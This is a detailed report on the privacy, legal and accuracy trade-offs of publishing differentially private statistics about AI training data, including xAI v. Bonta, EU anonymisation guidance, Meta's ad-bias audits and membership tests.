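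A developer could publish exact figures for broad categories of public text and add noise to the figures for everything else, including chat data, licensed archives and narrow topics. The exact figures would still allow a differencing attack on someone who asks the developer to delete her data, especially if she writes in a language with few speakers.

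## What can still be learned when the guarantee holds?

Suppose a developer knows who wrote each document, protects each person at ε = 2 as in the worked release, and makes no mistakes in its calculations. Readers can still learn a lot from the tables about groups of people and about the developer, because differential privacy hides only what one person's data adds. The guarantee also covers only the tables, so it does not limit what people can extract from the model or work out from exact figures published elsewhere.

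### Facts about populations

In 1954, Hammond and Horn published the first statistics linking cigarette smoking to death from lung cancer. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can now infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out that his insurer might raise his premiums or refuse to cover his treatment. He faces these consequences whether or not he took part in a study, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without him.

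*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) gives the example of a smoker born after 1980. The higher premiums are "clearly harmful" to him, but they cannot result from a disclosure of his data, because he was not alive when the study took place.

Differential privacy draws the line in the same place. Ten researchers, including Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and Nissim, defended this choice in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), an open response to critics of the 2020 census. They argue that calling the smoking inference a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

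Kenny and colleagues predicted people's ethnicity from their surnames and neighbourhoods, then checked the predictions against records of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with the differentially private census figures as with the older ones. Kenny and colleagues took this as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues reply that the method predicts from a general pattern, not from anybody's census form. If a voter moves across the country or changes her name, the prediction may change even though her ethnicity has not.

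Other researchers think this definition of privacy is too narrow. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) describes an attack that needs only two counts. Suppose 100 people in a dataset share an age, a job and a town, and 99 of them have a certain disease. If noise at ε = 1 is added to each count, an attacker who divides the second by the first gets about 99%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The attacker can then be nearly certain that anyone who fits the description has the disease. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call this "non-independent reasoning", meaning that the attacker learns about one record from others that follow the same pattern.

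If one of the 99 patients withdrew her data, the proportion would be 98 out of 99, which is still 99%. She could not have prevented the inference by herself, but all 100 people together could have. The disagreement is about whether privacy belongs only to individuals or also to groups.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) accepts that such inferences can do harm, but separates the question of which statistics are appropriate to publish from the question of how to protect the records behind them. That seems sensible, provided somebody answers the first question, since choosing an epsilon does not answer it.

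### Harm to small communities

The smoking example is persuasive partly because the study covered a small share of all smokers. In a small community, the data may cover almost everyone, so a fact about the group is nearly a fact about each member.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a workplace example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company asks the members of each team to rate its culture from 1 to 5, and tells the line manager only how many people chose each score. If everyone on the team answered and nobody gave more than 3, the manager knows that every member is critical. Noise would help a team of eight, because a published zero could hide one or two people who gave a 4, but it would not help much in a community of 3,000.

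Suppose a developer publishes a table of topics by language, and addiction accounts for 12% of the text in a language with 3,000 speakers, compared with 1% of the whole corpus. An employer or landlord could infer that people who speak the language are more likely to have an addiction, and hold this against any of them. The inference might also be wrong, since most of the text could come from a health charity or from outsiders writing about the community.

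A stricter epsilon is a poor remedy. The language table in the worked release has noise with a scale of 25,000 tokens. To give all 3,000 speakers together the protection that one person now has, the developer would need a scale of 75 million tokens. But the contribution cap limits their combined text to 30 million tokens, so the noise would hide the language's count. Its speakers then could not tell whether the model had learned from much text in their language, which would also harm them.

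The developer can do more by choosing its tables carefully, for example by leaving out sensitive topics for small groups. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) suggests that policymakers combine differential privacy with other privacy technologies or with rules on how people may use the data. These precautions make audits of bias harder, because an auditor may need exactly the table described above to show that a corpus portrays a minority mainly through stories about addiction and crime.

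### The developer's own secrets

Noise that hides one person's data is far too small to hide facts about a whole corpus. If a language has 100 billion tokens after capping, noise with a scale of 25,000 has a 98% chance of changing its total by less than one part in a million. The cap distorts the figures much more than the noise does. A competitor could therefore see roughly how much weight the developer gives to news, forums, Finnish or any other category in the tables.

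Auditors want this information, but developers consider it valuable. xAI is fighting even AB 2013 in court, although that law doesn't require such figures.

#### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. One of its claims relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which the government may not take private property for public use without fair compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and publishing a secret destroys it. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes a further difficulty for the state, which is that AB 2013 covers systems that developers released before the law existed, when they had no warning that they would have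 to describe the data.

xAI also relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The company wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, so that California would have to prove a compelling interest and show that the law is tightly fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, for which the test is easier to pass. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains, the state says the information helps people to compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. xAI's third argument is that the law is too vague.

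On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But xAI had described its secrets only in general terms, and it needed to be specific enough to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On the speech claim, the judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

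xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. In written arguments, which Popular AI summarises, the company said that competitors could learn which data to gather even from an incomplete description of its sources. California answered that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still had not named a specific secret it would have to reveal. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed in support of a relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

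The court had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI reports. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional claims open.

California's defence would be weaker if the state required developers to disclose a precise data mix. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the present law "modest on its face". A company facing a stricter law could point to a specific figure, such as the share of code in its training data, and explain what a competitor would gain from it. Adding noise to protect people would not address that complaint. A developer that publishes the tables voluntarily avoids the constitutional problem but still reveals the secret.

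#### Could noise hide the data mix as well?

Researchers have defined guarantees that protect facts about a whole dataset. Attribute privacy hides a summary property, such as the share of code in a corpus. Distribution privacy hides which general pattern the data came from, such as a mix dominated by web pages or one dominated by books. Attribute privacy works much like the Pufferfish framework, in that the developer first specifies the secret. If the secret is the share of code, the condition is

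Pr[M(D) ∈ S | the share is a] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ S | the share is b] + δ

for every set of outputs S and every pair of values a and b that readers should be unable to tell apart. The vertical bar means "given that". Ordinary differential privacy compares two corpora that differ by one person, whereas this condition compares corpora that may differ in trillions of tokens.

Suppose code makes up 10% of a corpus and the developer wants to stop competitors from telling whether the share is 10% or 30%. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would need a scale of 20 percentage points, the gap between the two values, so the published figure would be off by 20 points on average. An auditor who initially thought 10% and 30% equally likely could be at most 73% sure of either after reading it. The same limit protected the woman whose document was in the disease count, but here it blocks the audit because the auditor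 needs the number the developer wants to hide.

Keeping one share secret while publishing the others would not work either. The shares add up to 100%, so anyone could subtract the rest.

A developer could compromise by hiding only small differences. With a noise scale of one percentage point, a competitor could not reliably tell 10% from 11%, but an auditor would know the true share to within three points 95% of the time. That is precise enough to expose a claim that 8% of the corpus is not English when the real figure is 20%, but not to measure a language that makes up 0.1% of the corpus. Rounding to the nearest five points would give competitors and auditors similarly imprecise figures and be easier for readers to understand.

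### Text that the model can repeat

The developer also gives people access to a model trained on the same text. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) explains that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Somebody may then extract the data deliberately or come across it in ordinary use. For example, GPT-2 could complete Peter W.'s phone number, and it would have done so just as easily if OpenAI had published a table of statistics about its training data at ε = 0.1.

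Ordinary training adds no noise designed to limit one person's influence, so it has no finite epsilon. Under the composition rule, the table and the model together have no finite epsilon either, however small the table's own epsilon is.

Whatever the model reveals, the guarantee still limits how much the table can add. If an attacker has questioned the model and is now 50% sure that a woman's blog was in the corpus, a table at ε = 2 can raise that to at most 88%. If the model has recited a long passage that appears only on her blog, the attacker already has strong evidence that the blog was in the corpus, and the table adds little.

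A developer can address the problem directly by training the model with differential privacy, as Google did with VaultGemma. VaultGemma repeated none of its training text in Google's 2025 memorisation test, but that result is not evidence about a frontier model trained without differential privacy. The EDPB also cautions that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

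Even with a protected model, the developer could not just add the model's epsilon to the table's, because the two may refer to different units. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 covers only one sequence, so the bound for someone whose writing fills ten sequences is 20. A table at ε = 2 per person would bring that person's combined bound to 22, while adding the two stated epsilons would give only 4.

### Exact figures published elsewhere

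A privacy budget counts only the releases that the developer computes with differential privacy. Exact disclosures have no finite epsilon, so they do not appear in the total. A reader who sees "ε = 2" may not realise that those disclosures exist.

The EDPB shows the danger with two reports from a company. One gives the total pay of its engineers as €550,000. The other shows that there are six engineers, five of whom work in one team and earn €480,000 between them. The sixth must earn €70,000. Adding noise to one total would not have hidden this salary if the company had also published both exact figures.

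The guarantee already allows for an attacker who knows everyone else's data, so disclosing an exact list of other people's documents does not weaken a person's protection in the noisy table. Publishing an exact figure that includes that person's own data is a separate leak, which the table's guarantee does not cover.

#### Lists of domains

The EU form's list of the top 10% of scraped domains conflicts with the threshold in the worked release, which is meant to keep small sites unnamed. The form ranks domains by amount of content, so a prolific blogger's site may qualify. If a developer scraped 10 million domains, the full list would name a million of them, probably including many personal sites. Anyone could then confirm that the crawler had collected a listed blog.

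Developers have so far avoided this conflict by not naming the domains. A regulator that wants both full lists and strong privacy would have to change the ranking, perhaps by requiring developers to name only sites with many contributors. But that would hide small publishers, who are among those most likely to search such a list for their own work.

#### Court filings

Copyright cases can force developers to disclose exact sources. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta told copyright plaintiffs about nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it used in training. A federal judge in California said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A fuller answer would name more issues, and so reveal that Meta had collected the articles of every writer in them.

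The plaintiffs in such a case need exact answers, so a developer cannot offer a noisy count instead. The effect on privacy depends on who can read the filing. The EDPB applies the same reasoning to its example of the engineers, where only people who can obtain both reports can learn the sixth salary. A sealed court document therefore poses less risk than a public one, unless someone leaks it.

#### Earlier summaries

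If a developer has already published an exact count that exposed someone, adding noise to later statistics does not undo the exposure. Before each release, the developer should check which exact figures about the same data are already public, including in marketing material and research papers, and list them beside the epsilon. If it needs a new total, it can add up the noisy figures, which uses none of the privacy budget.

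### Would EU law treat the table as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. If the tables qualify as anonymous, the developer can publish them without treating them as personal data. The regulation does not specify a value for epsilon, and regulators have had to work out what anonymity means for models and statistics.

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists differential privacy among the techniques regulators should look for, but does not treat it as sufficient proof of anonymity.

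The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, then clarified that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had replaced the commenters' identities with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the codes may prevent an outsider from identifying anyone. But the agency could identify the commenters, so it still had to tell them who would receive their data.

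A public table has to meet a strict version of this test because anyone may read it, including investigative journalists and people who know someone in the corpus. The GDPR still applies to the raw text, which the developer still holds.

#### The three criteria

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria. The first is that no unique combination of attributes relates to a single person, and the second is that nobody can link a record to the same person's data elsewhere. Broad tables of languages and topics should pass both fairly easily because they contain no individual records. A table that named a one-author blog could fail, which is a good reason to set a high threshold for naming domains.

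The third criterion forbids any inference that is both "specific and meaningful". An inference is specific if it relates to one identifiable person. It is meaningful only if it is liable to affect that person's rights or interests and relies on the published data rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. A reader might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement is still anonymous because it reveals nothing from Connor's own data.

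The EDPB suggests a test that closely resembles differential privacy for checking whether an inference about a person comes from that person's data. The test runs the same anonymisation process on the original dataset and on a copy without the data of one person, John Smith. If an inference about him works in the same way for both results, it does not come from his data. By this test, the link between smoking and cancer is not personal data about any smoker.

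In the draft, "the population at large" means only a large group whose characteristics researchers have extrapolated from a sample. A small community whose members are nearly all in the corpus may not qualify, so EU law could give it more protection than differential privacy does.

#### How small must epsilon be?

Differential privacy limits how much the two results can differ, while the legal question under the guidelines is whether a reader's belief about the person becomes "significantly different". The guidelines set no number for this, and *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that they do not specify when to use differential privacy.

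Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, propose that a result should count as unrelated to a person if it depends only "slightly" on that person's data. They acknowledge a grey area between slight and significant dependence. Most people would call the possible effect of one person's data slight at ε = 0.1, and nobody would at ε = 10. The worked release, with its limit of 88%, is somewhere in between.

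For broad tables, the legal test may be easier to pass than that limit suggests. The 88% applies to an attacker who knows everything in the corpus except one person's writing, and hardly anyone outside the company is likely to know that much. An ordinary reader would learn almost nothing about an individual from the share of text that is in Finnish.

The choice of privacy unit could be a bigger problem. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, not just the average person. A developer that can guarantee privacy only for each document would have to consider people with hundreds of documents in the dataset, because their guarantee is much weaker.

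The GDPR also applies to calculating the tables, even if the results are anonymous. The developer needs a legal basis for using personal data in this way, and a specific exemption if the data includes sensitive information such as health data. It must tell people that it will use their data to produce anonymous statistics, and keep records of how it tested those statistics.

The guidelines are not final. The consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). EU institutions are also negotiating changes to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

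Under the current draft, a table of broad categories with ε = 2 per person would probably count as anonymous for the public. If so, a developer could not convincingly cite the GDPR as its reason for withholding the data mix. The developer might still have to treat its model as personal data if people can extract someone's phone number from it.

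## Are the protected figures accurate enough to check the data mix and bias?

A table that is safe to publish may still be too inaccurate to use. The noise hardly affects the figures for large categories but can make the figures for small ones useless. The contribution cap also leaves out some text, and the classifier mislabels some documents. These two errors are often larger than the noise, even if the developer is honest.

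### The same noise matters more in small categories

Suppose a developer publishes the number of documents in each language at ε = 1, counting at most 1,000 documents per person. The Laplace noise then has a scale of 1,000 documents. Noise with scale b exceeds t in either direction with probability exp(−t/b), which is 5% when t is about 3b. So the noise has a 95% chance of changing a language's count by less than about 3,000 documents, however many documents that language has.

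| Documents in the language | 95% of errors are within |
|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.0015% |
| 2 million | 0.15% |
| 50,000 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 60% |
| 500 | 600% |

An auditor could easily check a claim like "8% of the corpus is not English", because an error of 3,000 in a corpus of a billion documents is only 0.0003 percentage points. But a language with 5,000 documents could appear to have 2,000 or 8,000, and the count for a language with 500 has a 30% chance of being negative. A language needs about 30,000 documents for its count to be within 10% of the truth 95% of the time. At ε = 0.4, the share that the language table received in the worked release, it would need 75,000. This is unfortunate because speakers of small languages have the most reason to ask whether a model was trained on enough text in their language.

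Grouping small languages helps a little. Forty languages with 5,000 documents each total 200,000 documents, and a single noisy count of the whole group would be within 1.5%. Adding up 40 separate noisy counts would give an error of up to about 9%. The developer should therefore ask auditors in advance which groups they need. Communities still couldn't use a group total to find out how many documents are in their own language.

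This problem affects bias tables sooner because they divide the text into smaller cells. Suppose doctors are women in 40,000 passages and men in 60,000, and each count has noise with a scale of 1,000. The published share of women would usually be within two points of 40%. In a language with only 400 and 600 such passages, the same noise could produce almost any share. A reader comparing the two languages might see a large difference in gender bias that came entirely from the noise.

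Developers may tidy up the table by replacing negative counts with zero, which biases the figures upwards. With a noise scale of 1,000, a language that is absent from the corpus would then get an average count of 500. Across 1,000 absent languages, the counts would add up to about 500,000 documents that do not exist. An auditor should ask for the unedited figures, including negative numbers.

Anyone can calculate the likely size of the noise from the published ε and cap, but the other two errors are harder to see.

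### What a contribution cap leaves out

In a small language, a few people may have written most of the text. For example, a language might have 100,000 documents, where 2,000 people wrote 10 each and five people wrote 16,000 each. The table shows the effect of different caps at ε = 1.

| Cap per person | Documents counted | Documents left out | 95% of noise is within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,500 | 79,500 | 300 |
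| 1,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 16,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 48,000 |

With a cap of 1,000, the published figure would look fairly precise but be only about a quarter of the true one. If most English writers are below the cap, the English count would barely change, so this language's published share of the corpus would also be about a quarter of its real value. Nobody could calculate this error from ε and the cap alone, because it also depends on how much the amount of text varies from writer to writer.

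A cap of 16,000 would correct the figure for this language, but the same noise would go into every other row of the table. Noise of up to 48,000 would hide a language with 5,000 documents.

The developer can use a rough rule to balance the two errors. The average size of Laplace noise is the cap divided by ε, so raising the cap by one document adds 1/ε to the average noise in every row, or K/ε across a table with K rows. It also restores one document for each person still above the cap, so the total error is lowest when about K/ε people are above it. For 200 languages at ε = 1, that is about 200 people. The developer would have to estimate the right cap from public data or use some of the privacy budget to find it. The rule minimises the total error in documents, which may not be what a small language community wants.

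A cap can also distort figures on bias. If the five prolific writers produced most of the abusive text in their language, the capped table would make that language's text look much less abusive than it is, even though the model trains on everything they wrote.

The developer could warn readers by publishing the number of people who reached the cap in each language, with each person assigned to one language. One person changes that count by at most 1, so it would need very little noise. The developer could also publish the table at two different caps. In this example, the jump from 25,000 to 70,000 documents would show an auditor that a few sources dominate. Both options use some of the privacy budget. The developer may find it simpler to publish exact totals for newspapers, governments and other organisations that publish openly.

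### Wrong labels can matter more than noise

Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus are toxic, meaning abusive or hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents. The classifier will flag 0.9% of the corpus correctly and 1.98% by mistake, so the developer will report that 2.88% of the corpus is toxic, nearly three times the true figure.

In a corpus of a billion documents, that is an error of 18.8 million documents. The noise in the earlier example was usually below 3,000 documents, about 6,000 times smaller. Changing ε would make no visible difference to the 18.8 million figure.

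False alarms distort the results so much here because harmless documents outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1. They can also create the appearance of a bias that is not in the text. If the false alarm rate were 6% for documents in one dialect and 2% for the rest, documents in that dialect would appear more than twice as toxic as the others, even if 1% of each group were actually toxic.

Labelling gender is difficult too. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested a language model on 9,600 generated stories in which the main character's gender had been specified. The model gave the right gender for 90.5% of the stories, the wrong one for 5.5% and none for 4.0%. Counting "he" and "she" instead would have missed the 15.9% of stories that were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. If the model's error rates applied equally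 to men and women, a profession in which 10% of the characters are women would appear to have about 15%.

Topic labels have the same weakness. Cohen and colleagues' privacy proof for Calliope holds whether or not the model assigns documents to the right topics.

#### What an auditor would need to check the labels

An auditor who knew both error rates could correct the figure:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

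For the toxicity example, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which gives the correct answer of 1%. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If people had checked the classifier on 1,000 harmless documents, they would know that rate to within about 0.9 points, and the corrected share could be anywhere from about zero to 2%. To get the corrected share to within about 0.1 points, they would need to check about 75,000 harmless documents.

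Checking the classifier's output directly is more efficient. People could estimate the toxic share to within about 0.1 percentage points by reading 5,000 documents that the classifier had flagged and 5,000 that it had not. Reading a simple random sample of 10,000 documents, chosen without the classifier, would give an estimate within 0.2 points.

Either way, the validation data should meet several conditions:

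- The documents come from the corpus itself, chosen at random within each group, because a classifier that does well on a public test may do badly on old forum posts.
- The sample is large enough to give separate error rates for each language, dialect and type of source that the table compares.
- At least two people label each document without seeing the classifier's answer, and the developer reports how often they disagree.
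- The written instructions are public, so that readers know what counts as "toxic" or as "a doctor who is a woman".
- Nobody used the same documents to train the classifier.

This requires somebody to read private text. The developer would also have to add noise to any results it published from the sample, because the sample comes from the same people's documents.

### How well have noisy figures worked in other audits?

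Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), researchers at Oxford University, tested in *Access Denied* whether auditors can detect bias when privacy measures limit what they see. They simulated audits of two models, one that predicted whether people would reoffend and one that predicted healthcare coverage. The auditor had to measure how much each model's treatment of people varied between groups, which is one of the simplest tasks in this kind of audit.

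The simulated auditor had one of three levels of access: totals only, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them. The totals could include noise that made them differentially private. For the individual records, the researchers also tried removing information to reduce the privacy risk, and replacing real people's records with synthetic ones.

*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a summary of the research, reports that auditors could use the noisy totals to assess fairness accurately on a range of measures. Stripped-down individual records could lead to much higher error rates, and incomplete data was more likely to hide a disparity than to exaggerate it. Synthetic data also tended to make bias look smaller than it was. That is a reason to be careful with synthetic text that a developer might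 release in place of tables, although the study used records about people, not documents.

The result for noisy totals is encouraging, but a training corpus is a harder case. In an audit like this, each person adds one to a single cell, such as "women the model wrongly predicted would reoffend". At ε = 1, the noise would usually change that count by 3 or less. In the language table, where one person can contribute 1,000 documents, the noise is a thousand times larger. The auditors in the simulation also had a record for each person, which a developer rarely has for web text. The Oxford result probably applies best to chatbot data.

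Totals would limit auditors even without added noise. Zaccour and colleagues point out that auditors who see only totals can't investigate why a disparity exists or examine a group missing from the table. They recommend publishing such statistics as a minimum, in addition to giving auditors access to individual records.

#### Meta's housing ads

Meta has reported noisy figures about bias to an outside reviewer under a court settlement. In 2022, the US government accused the company of discriminating in how its algorithms chose which users saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), to build a Variance Reduction System to make the audience that sees an ad more like the audience eligible to see it.

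The settlement measures this by variance, which is roughly the share of an ad's displays that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If men should receive half the displays but receive 40%, the variance is 10%. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets for coverage, the share of housing ads with a variance of at most 5% or 10%. The settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026.

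Meta knows users' sex from their profiles but has no record of their race. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, then adds noise to the totals for each group. The settlement refers to a "privacy-enhanced" method of estimating race, without using the term "differential privacy", and says that Meta will use the data only in aggregate. Neither the settlement nor the letter gives a value for epsilon. The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, says that a separate agreement from January 2023 defines the privacy parameters. But Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write that Meta did not share epsilon with the auditor or include it in its documentation. Their paper does not give a value either, and its account is hard to reconcile with Guidehouse's.

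Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the government's consent. The settlement barred any reviewer that either side had already used in the case, and disputes over access to information could go to court. In practice, Guidehouse received totals for each ad but not the underlying records. The coverage it recalculated from those totals matched Meta's results exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but as Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse had little ability to check whether the totals were right.

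Guidehouse also ran a more informative test. It made up a set of users and ads, calculated the variance without noise, and had Meta process the same data 30 times with noise. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports from 2023 and 2024 give very different results for estimated race. The 2024 figures below are for ads with at least 300 displays.

| Test | Coverage without noise | Average coverage with noise |
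|---|---|---|
| 2023, variance up to 5% | 54.2% | 32.9% |
| 2023, variance up to 10% | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| 2024, variance up to 5% | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| 2024, variance up to 10% | 78.1% | 78.6% |

In the 2023 test, the noise made the ads look considerably more biased than they were. Variance can't be negative, so if an ad reached every group in perfect proportion, any noise would push its measured variance up. About 31% of the invented ads were within one percentage point of the 5% threshold, where a small change could move them across it. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data, so a reviewer could not have said whether that ad was a problem.

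In 2024, with different invented data, the noise had little effect on average and slightly helped Meta. Guidehouse identified two situations in which noise can help. In the first, many ads are just above a threshold, so noise moves more of them below it than above. In the second, many ads have so few displays that noise would make some counts negative, and Meta replaces those counts with zero. Guidehouse found that the first situation did not occur in Meta's real data, and accepted replacing negative counts with zero as standard practice. Meta met all its targets in both reports. In 2024, for instance, 64.0% of ads with at least 300 displays had a racial variance of at most 5%, against a target of 56.8%.

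The classifier's threshold also affected the results. Meta assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. When Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60% in its invented data, the average variance fell. Guidehouse judged 50% reasonable because it is common practice, but an auditor of a training corpus would have fewer established practices to rely on.

Imana and colleagues object more broadly that Meta could use the noise as an excuse if an outsider's measurements disagreed with its own. They also question why the reviewer needed protected figures at all, since it presumably works under strict legal terms and does not publish the underlying data. That criticism seems fair, because noise makes most sense for figures that anyone can read, and a confidential reviewer could reasonably receive exact ones.

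In their own experiments, they ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance, but each ad reached fewer people for the same money. The settlement counts displays rather than people, so a company could meet its target by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. More accurate figures would not have fixed that, because the problem was what the parties had chosen to count.

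An audit of a training corpus could use Guidehouse's test. An auditor would give the developer an invented corpus with a known data mix, have the developer produce the table many times, and measure how far the results were from the true figures. If a regulator set a threshold, such as a maximum share of toxic text, it should also decide beforehand what to do when a noisy figure is too close to the threshold to tell whether the corpus meets it.

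### Does a biased corpus make a biased model?

Counts can show how a corpus portrays people, including how often it mentions women and men, how often each appears as a doctor or a nurse, and whether the sentences about a group are mostly positive or negative. If the labels are accurate, an auditor could use a table of such counts to check whether the text about a minority is mainly about crime. It is much harder to predict from such a table how the finished model will behave.

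Gadhia and colleagues studied this with OLMo 3, a family of models developed by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. The researchers prompted four successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, and the prompts didn't specify the worker's gender. The first version had finished only pre-training. The second had also learned from example answers, the third from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and the fourth from tasks whose answers a computer can check.

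Each later version was more likely than the first to make the worker a woman. The odds were 2.31 times the first version's after the example answers, 2.77 times after the pairs and 3.14 times after the checkable tasks. If the first version chose women half the time for an occupation, 3.14 times the odds would mean choosing them about 76% of the time. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the models chose women more often than women's share of the US workforce would suggest.

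The researchers then looked for an explanation in the roughly 2.1 million example answers. Female words, such as "she" and "woman", outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, which the researchers consider too small to explain the change. They also used a classifier to label the gender of people mentioned in each of the 15 occupations, and found that most of the occupations were predominantly male. An auditor with a perfectly accurate table of women and men by occupation would probably have predicted a shift towards men.

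Other language models also favour women in stories. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that, of 106 occupations, 35 had women as the characters in more than 80% of stories and five had men. Developers' efforts to counteract stereotypes may explain some of this imbalance, and counting words in the pre-training text would not reveal the effect of those efforts.

A table of statistics about the pre-training text may help predict which occupations a model associates with women, even if it can't predict how often the model will choose a woman. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thaler and others, which traced links between gender and occupation from a pre-training corpus called Dolma into an earlier OLMo model. The model amplified the biases in the corpus. Later training reduced some of the disparities but left the occupational stereotypes in place. Gadhia and colleagues similarly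 found that the models chose women more often overall but still associated women with the same jobs as the first version did.

This evidence comes from small, open models, and Gadhia and colleagues analysed the gender balance of only one of the later datasets, so the shift could come from data they did not count. But some of what a model learns in those later stages would be hard to put in a table. For example, when a developer trains a model on pairs of answers, the model learns from which answer was marked as better, and both answers may mention the same number of women.

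Some kinds of bias don't involve the numbers of women and men. When the researchers specified the worker's gender, later training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was only 0.27 after training on example answers and was not statistically significant after the other two stages. An auditor could find this only by asking the model for many stories and comparing them.

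A company that wants to know whether a model is safe to use for hiring should therefore test it with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the model treats the two CVs in a pair differently, the corpus table may help the company find out why.

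## Can they show whether a particular work or source was used?

Differentially private statistics are designed to hide whether a single unit, such as one novelist's book, is in a corpus. The same statistics may clearly show whether a newspaper's 100,000 articles are in it, depending on what the developer chose as the privacy unit.

### How well can a test for one novel work?

Suppose the unit is a whole work and δ is zero. The novelist needs a test, meaning a rule that turns the published figures into "used" or "not used". Let S be the set of figures for which her rule gives "used". If D is the corpus with her novel and D′ is the corpus without it, the test's false alarm rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] and its success rate is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The definition of differential privacy already connects the two:

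success rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate

At ε = 1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore succeeds at most 2.718 × 5% = 13.6% of the time. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) gives this limit alongside a second one, which comes from applying the definition to the figures outside S:

success rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false alarm rate) / e^ε

The table shows whichever limit is lower.

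| Epsilon | Highest success rate with 5% false alarms | Highest success rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With Laplace noise, a well-informed novelist can reach the limit. Say she knows how many other novels are in the corpus and answers "used" if the published count is more than 2.3 above that number. At ε = 1, the noise pushes the count that high 5% of the time if her novel wasn't used. If it was used and adds one to the count, the noise only has to exceed 1.3, which happens 13.6% of the time.

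A better test would not help her, because the limit applies to every possible test, including one that combines all the developer's tables. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to limits of this kind on false alarms and missed detections.

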